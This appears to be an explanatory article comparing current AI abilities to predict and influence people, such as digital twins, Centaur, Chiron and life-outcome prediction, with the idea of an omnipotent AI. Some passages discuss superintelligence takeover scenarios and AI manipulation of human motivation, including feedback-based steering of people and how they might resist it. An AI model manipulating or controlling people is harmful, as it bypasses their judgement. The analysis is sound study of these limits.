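# Can AI predict and control human behaviour? Present abilities compared with an all-powerful AI

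## What an all-powerful AI would have to predict and control

As of December 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems can predict many things about people more accurately than a simple average does, and can shift some people's beliefs and choices. But no system can reliably foresee what a given person will do, or steer a person, let alone a population, to a chosen outcome. More capable AI will probably overcome some of these limits, but others will remain however intelligent the system is, because nobody can obtain all the information that perfect prediction would need.

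Some discussions of advanced AI imagine an omnipotent system that can predict everything, physical or psychological, and uses its predictions to achieve any goal it has. The phrase "omnipotent AI" appears to have no single source, and several writers associated with the idea claim only part of it. The scenario is most useful as a limiting case for comparison with real systems, much as imagining a frictionless surface helps physicists work out the effect of friction.

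### Laplace's intelligence

The idea of perfect prediction is much older than computers. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published its best-known version in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, English translation), he imagines an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything they act on, and that can analyse this information well enough to work out what follows. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

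People get no exemption. Laplace thought that even the freest will needs a motive to set it going, and called the contrary opinion an illusion. On this view, what someone will choose for breakfast next Tuesday is as settled as the next eclipse, and so is the path of a single molecule of air. The only difference between the molecule and a planet is that we know less about the molecule. (Laplace did not expect anyone to make up the difference. Astronomy gives a "feeble idea" of the vast intelligence, and the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from it.)

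A smaller example from the same essay is more useful for thinking about AI. There are three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white ones, and someone is about to draw a ball from urn C. Without more information, the chance that it is black is one third. Anyone who learns that urn A holds white balls should raise that to one half, and anyone who learns the same about urn B as well can be certain. The urns stay the same throughout, but nobody can get from one third to one half just by thinking, because someone has to look inside an urn first.

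Laplace's intelligence has the laws of nature, the data and the ability to analyse them, but being cleverer directly provides only the last of these. A very clever system could help with the other two by discovering laws or designing better instruments, but it would have to do experiments and build things, which takes time and access to the world. Laplace's intelligence also only predicts the future, so an all-powerful AI would need the power to act as well.

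### From "much smarter" to "able to do anything"

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Exceeding humans does not imply omniscience (knowing everything) or omnipotence (being able to do everything), but people writing about superintelligence often end up assuming one or both.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) starts from an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best human brains in practically every field". Because it would be better at research than any human, it would soon develop the technologies that people can already foresee, including advanced weaponry and "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation". Those technologies and its superior planning would make it very powerful, and "quite possibly" it would have no rival and could bring about "almost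 any possible outcome".

The argument depends mostly on the technology. A superintelligence would have to invent a way to control human motivation, build it and then apply it to people, and someone could accept the opening definition while doubting any of those steps. The argument is also qualified by the words "quite possibly", "almost" and "possible". It doesn't require an AI that foresees everything.

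Other statements are less sweeping than they sound. In the blog post *Reflections*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "With superintelligence, we can do anything else." The passage is about scientific discovery and prosperity, and "we" means people with very good tools. Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote more cautiously that, given abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". The introductory *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more intelligent than any human". A few lines later, it reports a much stronger claim, the belief of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, that a superintelligence would be "something approaching absolute power".

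The strongest version of the claim, that an AI could predict people exactly and control them completely, tends to appear as a description of what someone else believes. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten lists powers that AI takeover stories commonly assume, including that the AI "can simulate a human in detail to predict their actions exactly". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, which argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, objects that its opponents take intelligence and speed to "translate directly into omnipotent control". Neither is good evidence that the people described would put it that way.

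In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, and argue that intelligence has ceilings in some domains. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay conflated two claims, since there can be ample room above human ability without omniscience. For example, an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart people could do, working together at a hundred times human speed, would far surpass humanity and still not know everything. This seems right, so showing that an AI could not be Laplace's intelligence does very little to show that it would be weak.

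The extreme case can dominate a person's thinking even when they consider it unlikely. *The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018) describes one example. Wulfsohn's "god scenario" is the sudden arrival of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, Wulfsohn would have put its probability at much less than 50%, yet the alternatives "felt much less real".

Imagining an all-powerful AI can also help designers find flaws in their own systems, whether or not such an AI could ever exist. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* proposes that designers ask what their AI would do if it suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something terrible, they should treat that as a bug now, much as NASA would fix code that crashed a rocket whenever four planets lined up, even if no such alignment was due for a century.

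### The separate abilities

Laplace's single formula covers both molecules and voters. Actual systems have no such formula, and the scenario divides into separately testable abilities.

- **Predicting a person:** what someone in particular will answer or choose.
- **Predicting a life:** how things will turn out for that person over years, in health, work or money.
- **Predicting a group:** how a population will respond to a message, a price or a policy.
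- **Predicting world events:** elections, wars, market moves.
- **Predicting matter:** the weather, say, or the shape of a molecule.
- **Influencing one person:** by persuasion, which works openly through reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject, or by manipulation, which uses deception, pressure or hidden aims to bypass the person's judgement.
- **Influencing millions:** doing the same across a society, where people also talk to one another and hear from rivals.

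Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others. An insurer with a mortality table can predict fairly closely how many of 100,000 forty-year-olds will die within the year, but has almost no idea which ones. Someone who has been married for thirty years can often predict what their spouse will order in a restaurant, but is no better than anyone else at predicting an election result.

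For the parts that concern people, much of the current interest is in large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI system that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. The training procedure uses vast amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. People wrote most of that text, so the model also learns a good deal about people. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models.

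Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour*, a 2026 newsletter post, quotes the company Simile, which says it is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Such a model would do most of the psychological half of what Laplace imagined. Drawing on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, Stafford doubts that it will work. An LLM finds patterns in what people have written, from the simple ("Happy" tends to precede "Birthday") to the complex. It can repeat cases it has seen and fill in between them. Predicting what people will do in a situation unlike any of those cases is harder. Lee argues that this takes an account of *why* people act as they do, as Newton's mechanics covers both a kicked ball and a rocket. On this view, LLMs' answers about new situations will be no more than plausible.

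One reader replied that models of crowds already predict reasonably well and that nothing in the argument explains why LLMs could not improve on them. The reader has a point, because how a model learns does not settle how well it can generalize. But Stafford's worry does mean that good evidence requires the model to predict answers it cannot have read in its training text, preferably in situations that differ from the ones in that text.

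### Why prediction and control come apart

Laplace's favourite example of successful prediction was a comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would pull it off course, and it arrived within weeks of the date he gave. The prediction gave nobody any control over the comet, just as predicting an eclipse to the second gives an astronomer no control over the eclipse. Laplace remarks that people who begged Heaven to avert comets never prayed for the sun and planets to stop, because observation had soon shown them that such prayers were futile.

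A thermostat is the reverse case, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather or who will leave a window open. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to an engineering textbook, describes this loop of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the thing being controlled) as the central concept in control. The loop handles uncertainty well because its corrections respond to whatever went wrong, including things the designer never thought of.

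*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) contrasts feedback control with open-loop control, which means making a plan and carrying it out. Its example is a car's cruise control. An open-loop version would fix the throttle at the position that gives the right speed on a flat road, so the car would slow down when it climbed a hill. A feedback controller measures the speed and opens the throttle when the speed is too low.

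Control is a cycle of predicting the effect of an action, acting, observing the result and correcting. Even a thermostat relies on the prediction that heating warms the room. The less chance there is to observe and correct, the more success depends on the prediction being right. Someone who talks to the same person every day for a year can be wrong on most days and still make progress, because they can correct their mistakes. Sending a stranger a single message and never hearing back is open-loop control, since there is no chance to correct anything.

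Commenters on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* disagreed mainly about whether control requires prediction. Heninger and Johnson had suggested that people would be harder to manipulate if some of their behaviour is inherently unpredictable. One commenter replied that humans deal with unpredictable weather mostly by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that intelligence is as much about steering events as predicting them. Another insisted that no agent can control things beyond its ability to predict them. Both can be right if control requires only short-range prediction of what one's own next action will do. A third thought that people are easy to manipulate anyway, and that many manipulators succeed without superintelligence.

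But people, unlike rooms, can notice the thermostat and run feedback loops of their own. Another commenter pointed out that a controller with a tighter loop can cancel out interference from a much more intelligent source, unless the interference disables it first. Steering by feedback also needs continued contact. If an AI could guide someone only by constant correction, the same commenter suggested, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the influence. For these reasons, "control" should mean reliably bringing a person or population to a chosen outcome, even when they resist or circumstances change, while nudging some people some of the time should count only as influence.

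### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

Suppose five people rate, from 1 to 5, how much they enjoy meeting strangers, and their ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. A forecaster who knows from earlier surveys that the average is 4 predicts 4 for everybody. Three predictions are exactly right and two miss by one point, so the average miss is 0.4 points. Since the scale spans four points, someone could call the forecast 90% accurate. But it uses no information about any of the five people, so it predicts the same rating for the most sociable person and the least.

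A baseline guards against this. It is a simple prediction, often just this average, that a model must beat to show it has learned something. If the average already scores 90%, a model that scores 91% has added very little.

R-squared builds the comparison in. Square each miss of the forecast and add them up, do the same for the misses of the average, and then:

R-squared = 1 − (forecast's squared misses ÷ average's squared misses)

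R-squared is the share of the variation between cases that the prediction accounts for. A perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, the forecast is the average, so both sums are 2 and R-squared is 0. R-squared falls below 0 if the forecast does worse than predicting the average would have.

Correlation measures whether predictions and answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. A forecaster might know the five people well but think they are all a bit gloomier than they are, and predict 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

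| | Average for everyone | One point too low for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Accuracy" on the scale | 90% | 75% |
| Correlation | none (the predictions never vary) | 1 |
| R-squared | 0 | −1.5 |

The gloomy forecaster gets every answer wrong but ranks the five people correctly, so whether the forecast is good depends on what it is for. Correlations also look more impressive than the corresponding R-squared. A correlation of 0.5 gives an R-squared of only 0.25, or a quarter of the variation, even after the best straight-line correction for errors like the gloomy forecaster's.

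Influence needs a different measure, the treatment effect: the difference that an intervention makes. Say that researchers assign 2,000 people at random either to discuss a proposal with an AI or to discuss nothing, and that afterwards 36% of the first group support it against 30% of the second. Since chance alone decided who went where, the groups should have started out much alike, and the best estimate of the treatment effect is 6 percentage points. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. (A press release might prefer "a 20% increase", which is the same result, since 6 is a fifth of 30.)

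The 6 points are a net figure. The conversation may have won over six people in every hundred, or won over ten and put off four. The experiment cannot show which happened, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Either way, 64 in every hundred still do not support the proposal after talking to the AI.

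## Predicting what a particular person will answer or choose

Simile aims to predict human behaviour in any situation, and already sells simulated customers to firms such as CVS Health. Centaur is an LLM trained on records of psychology experiments. Its lead developer, Marcel Binz, says in Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* that it can predict behaviour "in any situation described in natural language".

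Researchers can test a model by having it predict a real person's answer to a question, then comparing the prediction with what the person says. Most of the evidence comes from tests like this, so it is more about what people say in surveys than what they do.

### How a digital twin works

A digital twin is an LLM given information about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 US adults. They revised the study in November 2026, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

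1. An AI interviewer talks with each participant for about two hours. It reads out questions from an existing script, starting with a request for the story of the person's life, and makes up follow-up questions as it goes. If someone mentions loving nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about their favourite trails. A typical participant speaks about 6,500 words.
2. The participant fills in a personality questionnaire and the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and also plays some economic games for real money.
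3. The researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into the model's prompt, which is the text it works from. They first remove the survey answers that they want it to predict.
4. They add a question with its answer options, and the model picks the one it expects this person to choose.
5. They compare the model's choice with the person's real answer.
6. Two weeks later, the participant answers the same questions again, which shows how consistent people are with themselves.

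The model is the same for every participant, and only the prompt changes. The interview already contained the answer to about one question in ten, even though the researchers had removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the script. For about another four in ten, the interview contained information the model could reason from. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work.

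These are the results for 150 GSS questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only (age, gender, race and so on) | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| LLM with both, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
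| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added only about one percentage point of accuracy over guessing the most common answer. With the interview and the surveys together, the twin closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview's transcript, the interview-only twin's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

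The 2024 version of the study reported that twins were 85% as accurate as participants repeating their own answers. On the same scale, the newer twins score 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5). But a high score is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%.

A good enough model could predict people better than their own previous answers do, so 79.5% is not a strict upper limit either. Suppose someone says "agree" four times out of five and "disagree" the rest of the time. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time.

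The twins did much worse on the economic games. In one of these, the dictator game, a participant decides how to split some money with another person who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with demographics and 0.29 for twins with both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and participants repeating their own choices were off by 0.21. The two-hour interviews and survey answers therefore did not help the model predict how people would split a few dollars. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

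Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the initial analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Accuracy and telling people apart

A larger set of questions produced much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) started from a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and finances. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in total, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. They then gave the same tasks to the participants' digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 with all the earlier answers in their prompts.

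The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the answer scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between twins and humans across people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
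| None (random answers, no LLM) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

By the first measure, the twins are about 75% accurate, but having hundreds of a person's answers makes them only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than having no information about that person. By the second, the same answers more than double the correlation, but it remains weak, and the researchers compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

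An example from the paper shows how accuracy and correlation across people can disagree. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A twin that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both, missing each by one point. A twin with full information might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but correctly identifies who feels less in control. Accuracy depends mostly on how close a prediction is to the answers people typically give, whereas correlation across people depends only on how well the predictions tell them apart. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to cancel needs predictions with a high correlation.

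Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. First, the answers differed less from twin to twin than from person to person on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answers were typically closer to those of an LLM with no information about the person than to the person's own. Second, the answers were stereotyped, staying close to those of a twin that had only demographics. Third, they were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Fourth, they showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of technology, including hiring algorithms, than the real participants' answers did. Fifth, they were too rational and well informed, and were correct on factual questions that the participants got wrong.

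The studies also bear on Stafford's worry that LLMs may only be repeating what they have read. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training text.

Better information and a newer model reduce some of these distortions. Park and colleagues repeated several of the checks with Claude Opus 5.5. A twin given only demographics agreed with a generic LLM 75% of the time and with the person it represented 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, its agreement with the person rose to 73% and its agreement with the generic LLM fell to 64%. Across eight statistical distortions, the richer information closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographics-only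 twins and real people, but it did not reduce the excessive rationality in the games.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

A low correlation could mean that the model is missing something about the person. It could also mean that people answer partly at random, in which case no model could do much better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these two possibilities by splitting each answer into four parts:

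answer = item mean + person's general tendency + person's tendency on this question + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. Suppose that people rate how much they like jazz from 0 to 100 and the average is 50. Ana tends to answer 4 points above average on everything, so her general tendency is +4. She particularly likes jazz, which adds 21. But today she is annoyed by her neighbour's saxophone playing, which takes off 5. Her answer is 50 + 4 + 21 − 5 = 70.

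Nobody can see the last three parts separately in a single answer. But if Ana answers again a month later, her general tendency and her liking for jazz should still be there, while the effect of the saxophone should not. Subtract the item mean from both of her answers, and what remains is:

first deviation = stable part + first noise

second deviation = stable part + second noise

If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the deviations share only the stable part, so their correlation across many people and questions equals the stable share of the variation. Ahn and colleagues calculated this correlation for 49 questions that participants in the 500-question dataset had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart, and got 0.612. So 61.2% of the variation around the item means is stable and 38.8% is noise. People's tendencies on particular questions account for 54.8 percentage points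 of the stable part, and their general tendencies account for only 6.4.

The 61.2% is a test-retest ceiling, the most that a predictor could account for given how much people's answers change from one occasion to the next. It applies to a predictor that has no information about what causes those changes. An AI that had some of that information, for example because it had heard the saxophone, could do a little better.

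The LLM accounted for 5.28% of the variation, about 9% of the ceiling. Of the remaining 94.7 percentage points, 38.8 were noise and 55.9 came from stable facts about how these people answer these questions.

The remaining possible explanations are that the model made poor use of the information or that the records did not contain it. To find out how much information the records contained, the researchers used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a person's earlier answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. The results were as follows.

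| Predictor | Share of variation around item means |
|---|---|
| The item mean, for everybody | 0% |
| LLM with the person's records | 5.3% |
| Ridge regression on the same records | 15.4% |
| The person's own earlier answer | about 37% |
| The whole stable part | 61.2% |

(The 37% is 0.612 squared. An earlier answer falls well short of the ceiling because it contains noise of its own.)

The regression therefore gained nearly three times as much from the records as the LLM did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LLM, though, because the regression had also been trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Those answers showed whether anxious people like jazz, for example, whereas the LLM had to infer this without them. The regression cannot make a prediction for a question that nobody has answered yet.

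Even with this advantage, the regression reached only a quarter of the ceiling, so the records probably lacked much of the necessary information. A general record of someone's personality and finances may have no bearing on whether they like jazz, for example. In their 19 new studies, Peng and colleagues tried a machine-learning method that can pick up complicated patterns. After training on 650 people's answers to each question, it still had a correlation below 0.29, which means it explained less than 8.5% of the variation. The twins, which needed no answers to the new questions, did as well on this measure as the method did after training on about 180 people.

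The LLM did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions. The tendencies it picked up on particular questions accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten policy questions but 0.4% on 29 questions about other things, although people's answers to both kinds reflected stable tendencies of this sort to about the same degree. Political opinions tend to go together, so a model that has several of someone's opinions can make a good guess at another.

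This probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. In all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the LLM was less accurate than predicting the item mean for everybody, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. Park's twins were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than predicting the most common answer. But Park's twins predicted answers to a social survey from the person's other answers to the same survey and a long interview about their life and views, while Peng's twins were tested on newly designed studies, often on subjects that the earlier questions had not covered.

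Park's study also used a newer model, and it is hard to say how much that helped. Peng's team found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better overall than GPT-4.1. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including some from mid-2026, on tasks such as predicting one answer in a 50-question personality test from all the person's other answers. GPT-4.1 got 46.4% right, the much later GPT-5.6 Sol 48.0%, and Claude Opus 5, the best, 49.0%. Given only the person's demographics, no model got more than 32.4%. Newer general-purpose models seem to be better at this, but they have improved more slowly at it than at other tasks.

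### Training a model on human behaviour

Developers train general-purpose LLMs to be helpful and correct, not to respond as people typically do. Another approach is to fine-tune an existing LLM (train it further) on data about what people did.

Centaur, the best-known example, was trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the *Nature* paper that introduced it. Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* reported that Centaur predicted behaviour better than several established models of human thought every time, and could handle circumstances that were not in its training data.

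Centaur did less well in other researchers' tests. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur performed worse than those built on GPT, possibly because Centaur started from an older model or because the questions had an unfamiliar format. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Centaur came 18th out of 20 at predicting individuals but second at reproducing the overall distribution of answers.

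These two results are compatible. Suppose that 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that randomly picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time matches the population, but is right about an individual only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks A is right 70% of the time, but wrongly predicts that nobody chooses B. Centaur's answers were nearly as varied as people's, while those of the leading general-purpose models had only 53% to 70% of the human spread.

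Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at telling people apart. When Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues later calculated that the share of the variation it captured through people's tendencies on particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. The added spread mostly did not reflect how the participants actually differed from one another.

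The most ambitious recent attempt is Chiron, an LLM that Ye, Huo and colleagues released in November 2026 (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*). They trained it to estimate psychological traits from a person's writing or answers, predict that person's other answers, and simulate groups of people. To test its predictions of individuals, they gave it part of a person's record and had it predict the rest, in 29 areas ranging from personality tests to social media posts.

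Chiron's average accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for three frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Chiron came first in 28 of the 29 areas. So specialised training can produce more accurate predictions than general progress in LLMs has so far.

Chiron's advantage was mostly in areas it had trained on, although the people in the test were new to it. In those areas it scored 0.522, and the best other model scored 0.425. In the four areas researchers had kept out of its prediction training, Chiron scored 0.391 and the best other model scored 0.370. Some of the larger gain may come from having learned how people usually answer those questionnaires, which is useful but isn't knowledge about the individual. The narrow lead in unfamiliar areas is more relevant to a claim about "any situation".

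Chiron's results for groups were more impressive. Ye and colleagues had the models simulate the participants in 15 experiments that were not in Chiron's training, and compared the simulated effects with the human ones using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. Chiron's effects differed from the human ones by 0.224 on average, and the frontier models' by between 1.254 and 3.895. By convention a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect, so even the best frontier model's average error was bigger than a large effect. The errors were this big because the frontier models' simulated participants gave such similar answers, and dividing by a very small spread turns even a small difference between groups into a large *d*.

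To avoid this, the researchers had trained Chiron on artificial participants whose answers matched the averages and spreads in published experiments. Chiron also got the direction of the effect right 90.5% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the best of the other models. But it correctly identified only 20 of the effects that were statistically significant in humans (unlikely to be due to chance alone), while the other models identified 29 to 31, partly because they declared almost everything significant. Of the comparisons with no significant effect in humans, Chiron correctly recognised 14, and the others recognised between two and five.

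### From answers to actions

One of Stafford's readers objected that surveys and focus groups are already poor guides to what people will do, so a model that recreates them perfectly would be a poor guide too. The economic games support this objection, although they are artificial tasks. Records of what people do on their phones are closer to ordinary life.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used records of 2.12 million interactions by 200 people over three months on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also has live streams, adverts and shops. Given a user's profile, history and the video or product in front of them, a model had to predict whether they would like or buy it, how long they would watch, or what they would write to customer service.

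The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, had a combined score of 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators with engineering degrees, who could search through the same information, averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. They did not know the users and made mistakes by overlooking things in the long histories, so a higher score is possible. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

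A person's own history helped the model Qwen3-235B predict what they would do. One test in effect compared an occasion when a user did something, such as liking a video, with one when they did not, and checked whether the model rated the action as more likely on the first. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 67% of the time with the user's own history, 52% with no history, and 49% with someone else's history.

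However, giving the models up to eight times as much history produced no consistent improvement, even though the useful clues are often old. The researchers traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through the records and found that more than 60% depended on something that had happened over three days earlier. In one case, a search for the brand Xiaomi led to a purchase 12 days later, after a series of videos and a live stream. A model has to pick out those few events from thousands of unrelated ones.

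The models also made the simulated users too enthusiastic and too similar to one another. Real users mostly scrolled past and responded positively less than 10% of the time, but the simulated ones were far more active. Real customers often got angry with customer service, while the simulated ones stayed polite. Chen and colleagues point out that the simulations are therefore poor at spotting users who are about to leave the platform, because the models leave out the negative reactions that serve as warning signs.

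## Predicting how a person's life will turn out

The digital twins had to predict answers that people could give straight away. Predicting a life outcome, such as a teenager's grades or whether a couple will have a child, means using only records up to a set date, then waiting years to check the prediction. In the meantime parents die, firms close and people fall in love, and none of this is in the records. Because nobody can live through the same six years twice, there is also no direct equivalent of the test-retest ceiling.

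*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. By the time the children were 9, the study had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, home visits and tests. The study had also just collected data at age 15, which outsiders had not yet seen. The organisers gave competing teams the childhood data for every family and the age-15 outcomes for half of them. The teams trained models on that half and predicted six outcomes for the rest: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part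 in job training.

The best entries from the 160 teams had an R-squared of only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate.

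The teams used very different methods but made much the same predictions. For every outcome, even the two entries that disagreed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The largest errors were for unusual cases, such as children with very high or very low grades.

### From six outcomes to hundreds

The organisers may simply have picked six difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same families' data from birth to age 9 to predict 484 things about them at age 15, from how often the teenager ate breakfast to the household's income. They automatically trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another, because the top score among thousands of models is usually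 partly due to luck.

The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everybody.

The highest score was 0.63, for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent. Height scored 0.62 and household income 0.53. Most of these outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course, so measurements from years earlier help predict them well. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the winning model. Across all the outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

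Outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about teenagers, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02. Scales that combine several questions had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because chance variation in single answers partly cancels out. But predictability varied a great deal within each group, so the type of outcome is a weak guide to how predictable it will be.

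Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half the sample and tested standard machine-learning methods rather than LLMs. On the five outcomes that were also in the Challenge, their scores were similar to the winning teams'.

### Where the errors come from

After the Challenge, one of its organisers, Sara McLanahan, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, offer a way to think about this. Imagine grouping together all the people whose records are identical. Then:

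average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes within these groups. Learning error is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the groups' true averages.

Suppose three children make up one such group, and their grades at 15 are 2, 3 and 4. The model has to predict the same grade for all three, and the best choice is 3, which gives an average squared error of 0.67. If the model predicts 2.5 instead, the error rises by 0.25 (0.5²) to 0.92. A better algorithm could remove the 0.25, but only more information about the children could reduce the 0.67.

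So "irreducible" here means irreducible with these records. Yan and Rahal (2024) stress this in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and suggest that with other information "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future".

To find out what was missing from the records, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child's grades had been far from the winning model's prediction. Events after age 9 explained some of the errors. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. That term he took his classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

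In other cases, the information existed by age 9 but nobody had recorded it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey did answer a survey question about how close she felt to her mother, choosing the lowest of four options, "not very close". That answer put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant, although her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

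These explanations benefit from hindsight. Plenty of teenagers play video games in basements and get good grades, so a question about basements might not have improved the predictions much. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made a big difference.

Adding variables reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error unless the data also covers more people. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost nobody has an exact match, so a model has to generalize from people who are only roughly similar.

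### Learning from a whole country

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) uses Danish national registers of health, work, income and addresses, covering about six million residents. It argues that individual predictions can be accurate when the data are this detailed.

Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs. The researchers turned each entry in the registers into a short string of symbols, and each person's life from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of these strings. They trained the model first to fill in hidden symbols and recognise whether events were in the right order, and then to estimate whether a person would survive the next four years. They tested it on people aged 30 to 55, whose deaths are relatively hard to predict.

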